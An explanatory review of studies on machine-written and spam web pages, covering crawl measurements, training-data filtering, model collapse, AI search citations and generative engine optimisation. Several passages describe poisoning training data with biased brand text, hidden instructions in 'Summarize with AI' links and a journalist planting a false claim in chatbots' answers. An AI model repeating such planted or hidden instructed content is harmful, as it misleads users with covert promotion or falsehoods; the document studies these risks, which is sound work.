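Someone who gives up on search because of spam may get the same spam from a chatbot through its training data. A spam page can influence an answer this way only if a crawler saves it, the developers' filters let it through, and the model learns something from it. Studies have examined all three stages, but most measured machine-written or false text rather than SEO spam.

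### How much of the crawled web is machine-written

Much training data comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly once a month. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a free program that looks for wording patterns typical of language models. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship.

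Open Pangram scores each text from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by AI). Pew Research Center counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot then edited heavily. Pew chose this threshold to match the results of Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector from the company that makes Open Pangram. The two programs agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but most pages are plainly human, and even two mediocre detectors would agree on those. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT's release, and nearly all of those must be mistakes.

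Many pages in a snapshot are years old, so the 10% understates how much new writing comes from AI. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. But only 10–15% of pages have a date in their code, and these are not a random sample. For instance, news articles and blog posts are more likely to have dates than shop pages.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. For English pages alone, they estimated 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure.

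Both teams used Open Pangram, but Pew reported the share of pages that it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors. They estimated these errors from a second detector, texts of known origin and pages from before 2022. The basic idea of such a correction fits in one line. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then

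flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f).

Pew's detector, Open Pangram, flagged 10% of pages, and it wrongly flags about 1% of human-written pages. If it catches 90% of machine-written pages, the true share is 10.1%. If it catches only half, the true share is 18.4%. For the true share to match the 32.8% reported by Visokay and colleagues, it would have to catch only 28%, which would make it a very poor detector. The two teams therefore probably also got different results because they counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages. These short pages make up 42% of what Common Crawl saves, and machine-written prose is bound to be rarer on them because they contain so little prose of any kind.

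The two studies agree much better on where AI text is common:

| Domain ending | Pew: share of English pages flagged, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues: estimated share of pages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also found that the growth is speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles had held steady at around 50% since about January 2025. These findings can both be true, because if half of all new pages are machine-written and almost no old ones are, the share in the whole archive will keep rising as new pages are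 added.

### Machine-written pages that are and aren't spam

Machine-written text is most common on obscure websites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. On the best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and Harvard's, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. The poorly connected sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Machine-written text isn't necessarily spam, since a roofer's page written by ChatGPT can still help someone who needs a roof repaired.

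Some machine-written sites resemble spam. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for sites whose prose comes mostly from language models with little human input. They judged each site on 15 pages, because a detector that is often wrong about a single page is much more reliable over many. On test sites of known origin, their method mislabelled 0.12% of the human-written ones. Of the Common Crawl sites they could judge, 2.0% were mostly machine-written in late 2022 and 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. They consider these figures lower bounds, since their detector misses text from the newest models.

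He and Govindan found that these sites sold goods and services more often than other sites. The sites were less likely to try to keep readers, for example with subscriptions, and appeared to earn money from one-off visits. Many had the same owner. The operator of the weedkiller pages runs much the same business.

He and Govindan used only pages that passed an adapted version of Dolma's quality filter, a set of rules for selecting text to train language models. Every site they counted as machine-written had at least 15 pages that passed, which suggests that such rules do not keep machine-written prose out of training data.

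### Whether machine-written pages contain more errors

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine-written pages are mostly false, which would make their spread alarming for anyone who trains a model on them. They used English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month with only one per site. By mid-2025, their detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This figure matches Pew's partly by coincidence, since Pew looked at individual pages dated from late 2022 to July 2026.

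To measure accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini pick out up to five checkable claims per website, and 50 people then looked them up. The share of claims they found false did not rise in months with more AI text. The correlation was −0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.27). Yet 75% of American adults surveyed for the same study said they were running into false information more often as AI content spread.

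This result is weaker than the size of the web sample suggests. Fifty people each checked five articles, so they covered at most 250, or about seven per month, and could easily have missed a real increase in errors. The test also compared whole months, so it doesn't give separate error rates for machine-written and human pages.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI text made the web more uniform. Pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and their tone was much more positive. The researchers measured repetition by how far a standard program could compress the text, and found no significant increase. They found no clear sign of extra padding or falsehood.

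### How the developers of Olmo 3 filtered the web

Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes the data and filtering steps for its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow a page through the whole process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024.

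| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Repeated passages inside documents | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | about 67% |

About 1.2% of the original documents were left at the end. This figure doesn't measure how much of the web is junk, because the rules also removed every page that was not in English, and Common Crawl saves many pages repeatedly.

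Only the rule-based filters target spam directly. They first drop sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content. They then remove documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols or too few letters, are very repetitive, or include common spam phrases. Ettinger and colleagues used a separate rule for scientific PDFs, removing those in which spam or SEO keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words.

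The weedkiller operator's pages would probably pass most of these steps. A new site is unlikely to be on the blocklist, and a few hundred words of reworded advice have normal length and vocabulary. The three pages differ in wording, so the search for copies probably wouldn't remove them. Before any of these steps, software strips each page down to its text, which removes the banners and the affiliate links that Bevendorff and colleagues counted in search results.

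What happens to such a page depends mostly on the last step, in which a classifier scores every document for quality. The classifier is trained on examples of good and ordinary text. One of the four sources of good examples was a collection of simple explanations that people had written on Reddit, and the other three consisted largely of conversations with chatbots. The ordinary text came from a general sample of the web. A classifier trained like this could well give machine-written pages higher scores, because chatbots wrote many of its good examples.

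Ettinger and colleagues then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers and used the higher tiers more. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times. A machine-written page that resembled a good explanation could therefore appear in the training data several times.

None of these steps tests whether a page is true or whether a person wrote it. Developers could add an AI detector, but He and Govindan found that cheap ones miss text from the newest models, and estimated that a commercial one would cost over 300 times as much.

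### What gets past the filters

*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) gives the most direct count of spam in filtered data. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset whose makers had already filtered it with rules and removed duplicates. After the researchers tidied the labels, 86% of lines counted as clean and 2.23% as promotional or spam. Two people checked a sample and mostly agreed with the labels.

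The 2.23% is probably too low as an estimate of SEO spam. The model classified pages line by line, in batches of up to 15 lines, so an article about herbicides would count as clean if every sentence read normally, even if the article was useless to a gardener.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether filters catch false or biased text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues replaced readers' comments with biased claims in copies of crawled pages, then ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. The rules let through 28.8% of these pages, the language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest. In total, 5.5% of the altered pages survived, compared with 7.2% when the original comments were left in place. The filters would have removed most of these pages whatever the comments said,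 and the biased claims made little difference.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied text and computer code from a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers fluent material with deliberate errors. They checked samples by hand and found errors in 69.6% of the text documents and 66.5% of the code. They then ran the material, along with ordinary unfiltered pages and code, through four published filtering pipelines.

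| Pipeline | Faulty material that survived | Ordinary material that survived |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |

Faulty text seems to have survived filtering in FineWeb and C4 more often than ordinary pages because these pipelines keep only English, and only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. Assuming the pipelines removed all the other pages, about 31% of the ordinary English pages survived FineWeb and 54% survived C4. Faulty text survived somewhat less often than those English pages, though not because of its errors. Zhang and colleagues found that most of it failed a rule about the make-up of words, and that the same rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

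The code is more worrying. Almost all of it passed, and errors were as common in the documents that passed (65.2%) as they had been before. Similarly, the form of a sentence on a web page doesn't show whether it is factually wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence that quality classifiers favour chatbot-like prose. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on one of the chatbot collections that Ettinger and colleagues later used. When applied on its own, it passed 42.6% of the faulty text but only 11.2% of genuine English pages. However, the faulty text mostly imitates technical documentation, so the classifier may just favour that style.

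### How filters change the share of machine-written text

Filters can make machine-written text rarer or more common in the training data, depending on whether they remove a larger or smaller share of machine-written pages than of human-written ones. Suppose a crawl contains 900 human-written pages and 100 machine-written ones, and the filters keep 90 of the human-written pages, or 10%. If they keep 15% of the machine-written pages, the machine-written share rises from 10% to 14.3% (15 of 105 pages). If they keep only 5%, the share falls to 5.3% (5 of 95).

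How much of the filtered text is machine-written also depends on how much of the crawl was. If 32.8% of crawled pages are machine-written, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for English, the share after filtering would be 42.3% or 19.6% with the same two filters.

No published figure shows which of these cases is closer to reality. The survival rates from Graf and Zhang are for material with planted bias or errors, and ordinary machine-written pages may survive at higher or lower rates. Olmo 3's training data probably contain relatively little machine-written web text, because the crawl data end in December 2024. Open Pangram flagged 4.7% of the .com pages in Pew's samples from the second half of that year as machine-written, about half the share in 2026.

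### What spam and biased claims do to a model

A page in the training data may have no noticeable effect, since it is one among billions. Graf and colleagues tested this by training small language models from scratch on data that included text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

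The largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Without the added text, it favored the promoted brand in 52.5% of cases, close to chance. The figure rose to 71.5% when one word fragment in every thousand came from the added text, and to 63.7% when only one in 100,000 did. Affiliate pages also praise particular products repeatedly in similar words, so the experiment is a fair imitation of the effect they might have.

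The effect mostly disappeared when Graf and colleagues gave the models the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In the largest model, the promoted brand's share was then 53–55%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Small models kept more of the bias. Current chatbots are far larger than any model in this experiment, so they may be less biased still, but nobody has shown that the trend continues at that size.

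Junk text can also make a model worse in general. Henriksson and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on FineWeb text with and without the lines their classifier marked as low quality. The models trained on the cleaned text did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and reached the same level sooner, even with up to 25% less data. The cleaning removed stray code, menus, reference lists and legal notices along with spam, so the benefit from removing spam alone is unknown. HellaSwag also doesn't test factual knowledge.

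### Model collapse

A bigger worry is that models will increasingly learn from the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each new generation of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. Each generation became worse at predicting human text, and rare content disappeared first. They called this model collapse. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each generation's training data.

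Rare content disappears first because a random sample can miss it. Suppose one gardening page in a thousand mentions a trick for chalky soil, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the trick is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from those pages, the trick is permanently lost.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argues that this result depends on throwing away the old data. They compared two methods, replacing the data in every round and adding new synthetic data to all the earlier data.

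The mathematics is easiest to follow if the model has to learn a single number, such as the average time that grass seed takes to sprout. The first model takes the average of T real measurements, each with a random error of variance σ², so its expected squared error is σ²/T. The second model sees only T measurements that the first one made up. They scatter around the first model's wrong answer, and averaging them adds another σ²/T of error. If this continues, the expected squared error of the nth model is

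n × σ²/T,

which grows without limit.

If developers keep all the earlier data, the nth model averages n batches. The newest batch then has a weight of only 1/n, and it adds only 1/n² as much squared error. The total is

(σ²/T) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.645 × σ²/T, however many models follow. The limit of 1.645 is π²/6.

Developers could also throw away the old data but generate more and more synthetic text for each new model. The nth model then adds 1/n as much error as the first, so the total still grows without limit, though slowly. The table shows the expected squared error if σ²/T is 0.1.

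| Training data | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced each time | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Replaced each time, with ever more synthetic data | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Added to all earlier data | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Linear regression, where a model predicts an outcome from d different inputs, follows the same pattern with σ²d/(T − d − 1) in place of σ²/T. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) gives the error after n rounds of replaced data as approximately

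σ²φ/(1 − φ) + n × σ₀²φ₀/(1 − φ₀).

Here φ is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples for the final model, φ₀ is the same ratio for the earlier models, and σ² and σ₀² are the variances of the random errors in their data. The term before the plus sign is the ordinary error of a model trained on clean data, and the term after it is the error added by collapse. With 100 inputs, 1,100 examples and variances of 1, each fraction equals 0.1, so ten rounds of synthetic data raise the error from 0.1 to 1.1.

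*Context Collapse* (2026) supports the distinction, proving for a more general kind of linear regression that the error grows without limit with probability one if data are replaced, while the expected error stays bounded if data accumulate.

According to *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), even a small fixed share of synthetic data that are wrong in a consistent direction can stop a linear model from improving, no matter how much data developers add. In the grass seed example, suppose that 10% of the measurements come from a source that is always one day too high. The average will then be 0.1 days too high, a squared error of 0.01, even with a billion measurements. In general, the squared error can't fall below p²c², where p is the share of bad data and c is the size of their error. The two filters in the earlier example left 5.3% and 14.3% of machine-written text. If all of that text were biased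 in the same way, the minimum squared error would be about seven times as high with the weaker filter.

The two theories describe different kinds of error. Random mistakes mostly cancel out when developers keep the old data, but a false claim does not if thousands of pages copy it from one another. SEO spam is more likely to produce these repeated errors, because operators reword the same common advice and share an incentive to praise whatever pays a commission.

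In practice, developers keep old data. Common Crawl's early snapshots are still available, and Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of them. People also still write new pages, which none of these formulas include. A collapse like the one Shumailov and colleagues produced is therefore unlikely to happen by accident. The loss of variety Dolezal and colleagues measured is a more realistic concern, because it is already present in the data developers collect.

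### Synthetic data that developers make on purpose

Developers also deliberately train models on machine-written text. Olmo 3's developers first trained it on about six trillion tokens (word fragments), mostly from web pages, and then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. About 58 billion of the 100 billion come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic. These sources include mathematics pages that a language model rewrote and multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini made from Reddit discussions.

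Ettinger and colleagues tested many of these sources in short training runs before adopting them. Their rewritten mathematics pages raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, by 27.4 points. The questions from Reddit raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3 points compared with ordinary web text. But the researchers kept only the questions and answers from one large collection of machine-written text, because the other four parts, which included condensed versions of web pages and lists of facts, did worse than natural text.

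Machine-written text can thus be excellent training material when developers choose its source and measure its effect, but no one tested the weedkiller pages this way.

### What leading laboratories don't publish

Nearly all the detailed evidence about filtering comes from open projects like Olmo and FineWeb. Henriksson and colleagues note that developers of leading models now tend to withhold their full training datasets, which makes it hard to tell how they select text. Zhang and colleagues write that operators of commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't disclose what they fetch or store. Outsiders therefore don't know how much machine-written text is in the training data of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or how well the companies' filters catch spam.

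The companies may do better than the open projects because they can pay for commercial detectors and license text from publishers, and their own users' questions may reveal which facts their models get wrong. But they also need a great deal of recent text, and recent pages are the most likely to be machine-written. A company could reduce the uncertainty without releasing any of the text by running a detector on random samples of its crawled pages and its final training text, then publishing the percentage of machine-written text in each sample by the year it was written. Comparing the percentages would show whether the company's filters make machine-written text rarer or more common. Estimating the amount of spam would still require people to read some of the pages.

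## What tests of AI search show about spam in cited sources

An AI search system retrieves web pages after the user asks a question, so filters on training data don't screen those pages. A spam page published in the morning can influence an answer that afternoon.

Retrieved pages also seem to supply more of each answer than they used to. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) put 90 customer questions about 30 businesses to successive OpenAI models that could search the web. They used a second model to estimate how much of each answer came from training knowledge, which was about half for GPT-4.1 and 14% for GPT-5.6. The researchers' company, ora, rates websites on how easily AI agents can read them, so it stands to gain if retrieval is important. Questions about a company's prices also need current information, so the result may not hold for questions such as when the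 Suez Canal opened.

### A simulated web that fills with machine-written pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens to AI search as machine-written pages multiply. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a research collection of search queries, and used Google to fetch ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 more pages per question, each by merging a random selection of the ten originals and working in their distinctive keywords. The weedkiller operator could do the same with Google's top results for "best herbicides for lawns".

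Yu and colleagues added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, so the number of synthetic pages in each question's pool rose from zero to 20 out of 30. A ranker picked the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them with citations. A larger model then compared that answer with the known answer. They ran the test with two rankers: a language model and BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by how well their words match the query.

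| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of the top ten (BM25) | Synthetic share of the top ten (language model) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Both rankers favoured the synthetic pages. After five rounds, five of the 15 pages in the pool were synthetic, and on average more than four of those five reached the top ten. Random selection would have put about three there. By the last round, synthetic pages also made up 82–87% of the pages cited in the answers.

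Accuracy hardly changed because the synthetic pages did well by the test's own standard. The judging model rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An article that merges several pages is presumably more likely to include the right answer than any one of them.

These percentages don't apply directly to Google or ChatGPT. A real search engine chooses from far more than 30 pages and also uses links and spam detection, which the simulation left out.

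### How steady accuracy can hide a loss of sources

Yu and colleagues call the result "retrieval collapse", after model collapse, although they retrain no model. They argue that the system appears to work well while its sources become less varied. All 20 synthetic pages for a question come from the same ten originals, so eight pages that make the same claim may all have taken it from one original.

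Comparing pages doesn't catch mistakes if the pages all copy the same source. Suppose a yes-or-no question has three independent pages about it, each with a 70% chance of being right. A reader who takes the majority answer is right 78.4% of the time, and all three pages are wrong only 2.7% of the time. If all three copy one source, the majority is right only 70% of the time and all three are wrong the other 30%, even though each page is as accurate as before.

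The test could not detect this kind of loss because it scored answers to old questions and kept the ten original pages in the pool throughout. If the retired groundskeeper stopped writing, the operator's pages could go on repeating his old advice correctly for years, but nobody would report that a new weed had become resistant to the treatment he recommended. Yu and colleagues also inferred the loss of variety from the share of synthetic pages, without measuring how similar the retrieved pages were.

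### Misleading pages in the same simulation

In a second condition, the synthetic pages were meant to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait without using the originals, then replaced facts with plausible errors. The judging model still rated 38% of these pages as correct.

Even when these pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled only 19% of the top ten with BM25 and less than 0.1% with the language-model ranker. Their share with BM25 was higher, at 24%, when they made up half of the pool. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

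Much of the difference in ranking between the two kinds of synthetic page is probably due to wording, so it doesn't show that language models recognise false pages. The pages in the first condition were built from Google's top results and contained their keywords, but the misleading pages were not built this way. BM25, which only matches words and can't recognise an error, also ranked the misleading pages far lower than expected by chance. A false page assembled from top-ranking articles might do much better, but the simulation did not include one.

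### Machine-written pages that chatbots cite

Commercial AI search products also cite machine-written pages, though less often than the simulated system did. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram's commercial detector classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

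The true figure is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. That is still below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English pages in general, so there is no sign here that these products favour AI-written text. The subjects of the questions may explain part of this, since government websites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most cited sites, and a question about lawn products has fewer official sources.

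About 97% of the flagged pages came from outside those 25 sites, and two-thirds of the sites with any flagged page had only one. A short blocklist would therefore catch few of them. Some flagged pages came from the US National Institutes of Health's archive of medical papers and from the United Nations. Others came from Factually, an "AI-powered research tool" with the statement "Accuracy is hard" on its home page. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate or useful, so the 16% figure does not measure how many pages were spam.

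### Whether AI answers cite less credible websites

Three larger studies rated the websites cited by Google's AI features and reached different conclusions.

Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sites in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. They ran the same roughly 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. In all, they simulated searches from 243 countries and collected 2.8 million results. AI Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In every subject they examined, the overviews were also less varied in content than the snippets on the first page, even after a program had paraphrased both to even out differences in style.

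In Xu and colleagues' trending queries, by contrast, websites cited in AI Overviews scored 0.732 on average, compared with 0.645 for the other links on the same pages. Part of the gap is because 41% of the other links were to social media and other sites where users post the content, compared with 14% of the cited websites.

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. They rated the credibility of sources only for a separate set of questions about what members of the US Congress and their defeated opponents are known for. Sites rated medium or low made up 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary results, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini.

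| Study | Queries rated for credibility | Scale | Share of links with a rating | AI Overviews compared with ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Mostly questions from older research collections | Two classes, with medium and low merged | About 20% | Less credible |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Continuous, from 0 to 1 | 60% for overviews, 52% for the rest | More credible |
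| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about politicians | Share rated medium or low | About half | Slightly less credible |

The scale alone could reverse the result. Suppose the ordinary results for a query are two sites that each score 0.65, while the overview cites one site at 0.95 and another at 0.55. The overview has the higher average, 0.75 compared with 0.65. But if "credible" means a score of at least 0.6, both ordinary results pass and only one of the overview's two sources does.

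The studies also compared AI Overviews with different sets of links. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, which works out at about 41 per page, so they must have included many more than the usual ten or so organic results. Grossman and colleagues counted about nine per page. Someone who skips the video and social media links would see a smaller improvement from AI Overviews than Xu and colleagues report, and perhaps none. Aral and colleagues used the queries most relevant to factual questions, but about four-fifths of the links in their study had no rating.

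None of these ratings measures spam. They mainly cover news and other media sites, so the operator's weedkiller site would probably have no score.

### Where the extra sources come from

Google says that AI Overviews show information backed up by top web results, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. These extra sites were slightly more credible than the cited sites that did appear there (0.758 compared with 0.724), so Google does not seem to be choosing worse pages from lower in the results. A likely explanation for the extra sites is query fan-out, in which each related search brings in its own results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) also found that conventional rankings poorly predict which pages AI engines retrieve.

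Grossman and colleagues found much less overlap. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. It averaged 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, or roughly three shared pages if each list has nine. Their figure is lower partly because they matched individual pages, while Xu and colleagues matched whole websites against a much longer list. Low overlap doesn't mean that one list is bad. On a second measure that gives more weight to higher-ranked pages, Google's ordinary results had even less in common with Bing's than with the AI Overviews.

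Two studies disagree on whether AI Overviews favour well-known sites. Aral and colleagues found that the overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary results did, while Grossman and colleagues found that they did so less often. In the second study, the difference was small across all sources (36.5% for overviews compared with 37.8% for ordinary results) but larger for the first source listed, which came from a top-1,000 site in 40.0% of overviews and 52.7% of ordinary results. The two teams used different popularity rankings and queries, and Grossman and colleagues simulated searches only from the United States.

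Gemini's sources have a clearer gap. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews both cited but Gemini never did. All of them have opted out through the Google-Extended setting. When reputable publishers opt out, spam may make up a larger share of the sources an AI search system can still use, even if the total amount of spam hasn't grown.

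### Optimising pages for AI answers

Companies such as AirOps and Profound now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the successor to SEO for AI answers, as a service.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing a page can get AI search to cite it earlier. They had a model rewrite pages by, for example, adding statistics or quotations, adopting a more authoritative tone, or putting a summary for AI search models at the top. They then gave GPT-4o mini a query with a set of pages and compared how early it cited the edited page and the original. The test covered over 1,900 queries, some of which were requests for product recommendations and others questions.

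Only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject gave a statistically significant improvement, and none of the three involved answering questions. Tests with a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, found no significant improvements. The table shows how many places earlier, on average, the model cited a page. A negative number means it cited the page later.

| Change | Web questions | Retail products |
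|---|---|---|
| Adding statistics | −0.53 | −0.07 |
| Adding a summary for the model | +0.10 | +0.36 |
| Moving the page to the top of the list given to the model | +0.87 | +2.77 |

The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than their style. In a real product, that order depends largely on the search system, so Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary SEO remains essential. If they are right, the weedkiller operator has the same incentives as before. But Puerto and colleagues placed a page at the top themselves and did not test how hard it is to get there. They also used models from 2024 and left out deceptive methods.

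Techniques that did help became less useful as more sites adopted them, since only one page can be cited first. Changes to the AI products can also undo any gains. Finder and colleagues cite data showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by at least 86% within a week in August 2026, which would have hurt anyone who spent months promoting a brand there. They also cite a review of 45 studies that found no technique with a stable effect across platforms and over time. Yuan (2026) likewise writes in *AgenticGEO* that existing methods adapt poorly when the engines change, and proposes a system that adjusts itself.

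GEO techniques can harm the web even if they don't work. A shop that believes in them may pay for hundreds of pages that no chatbot ever cites but that people and crawlers can still find.

### Hidden promotion in answers

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a position paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026), argues that generative engine optimization (GEO) creates three problems even when it is legal and the pages are true. One is that influence becomes concentrated. A results page shows competing links, but an answer may name only two or three products, so a small change in the retrieved pages can alter what many people are told. Another is that the promotion has no label. Google marks advertisements as sponsored, whereas a model can repeat promotional text from a blog as if it were neutral advice.

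The third problem is that academics study a different activity from the one GEO companies sell. Most academic experiments, including the one by Puerto and colleagues, start with a page the model has already received. GEO companies also work on getting pages retrieved. They place material on several platforms, repeatedly question live chatbots, and adjust the material according to the answers. The poor results in C-SEO Bench may therefore understate what a persistent company can achieve. The companies publish few details of their methods, so outsiders can't easily check their claims of success.

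Wen and colleagues support their argument with examples but do not measure how often answers contain hidden promotion. They cite a Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or poor products. They call for commercial influence to be disclosed in the answer, for independent audits, and for better ways to challenge what an answer says.

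### A false claim that reached chatbots within a day

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that an article on a personal website can be enough to plant a false claim in chatbots' answers. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he published an article ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a championship that does not exist. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the Gemini app and AI Overviews both repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

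The speed suggests retrieval, because developers don't normally retrain and release a model within a day of a new page appearing. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, instead treats the case as one of corrupted training data. Retrieval can also spread a correction quickly. A reader's comment of 25 February under that post quotes an answer in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, described the article as deliberately fake. News coverage of the hoax was available for retrieval by then.

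Germain chose a topic that was easy to manipulate. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that the search trend for the topic is a flat line, so his page had almost no competition. The trick would be much harder with a question about the Suez Canal, which thousands of pages answer correctly. The risk is greatest for obscure questions, such as whether a small company is trustworthy or a new supplement works, because the only pages about them may come from the seller.

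His page was false, but it wasn't SEO spam in the usual sense, since he earned nothing from visits and a person wrote every word. An ordinary Google search could have found it too, but a reader who opened the page would have seen that the journalist had ranked himself first on his own website.

AI search can repeat a false claim that nobody planted. Several hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim.

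### What companies do about manipulation

Google applies its spam policies to AI answers and also seems to limit AI Overviews on fast-moving subjects. Grossman and colleagues saw them for 8.1% of trending queries, but for only 4.8% of those that had begun trending within the previous five days. They suggest this may be a deliberate safeguard, although it didn't prevent the boxing answer.

According to data cited by Finder and colleagues, searches limited to official websites rose from almost none to about a quarter of ChatGPT's background searches in August 2026, in the same update that reduced its use of Reddit. This should make a page like Germain's less useful for manipulating its answers. It could also make answers about a company depend more on what that company says about itself.

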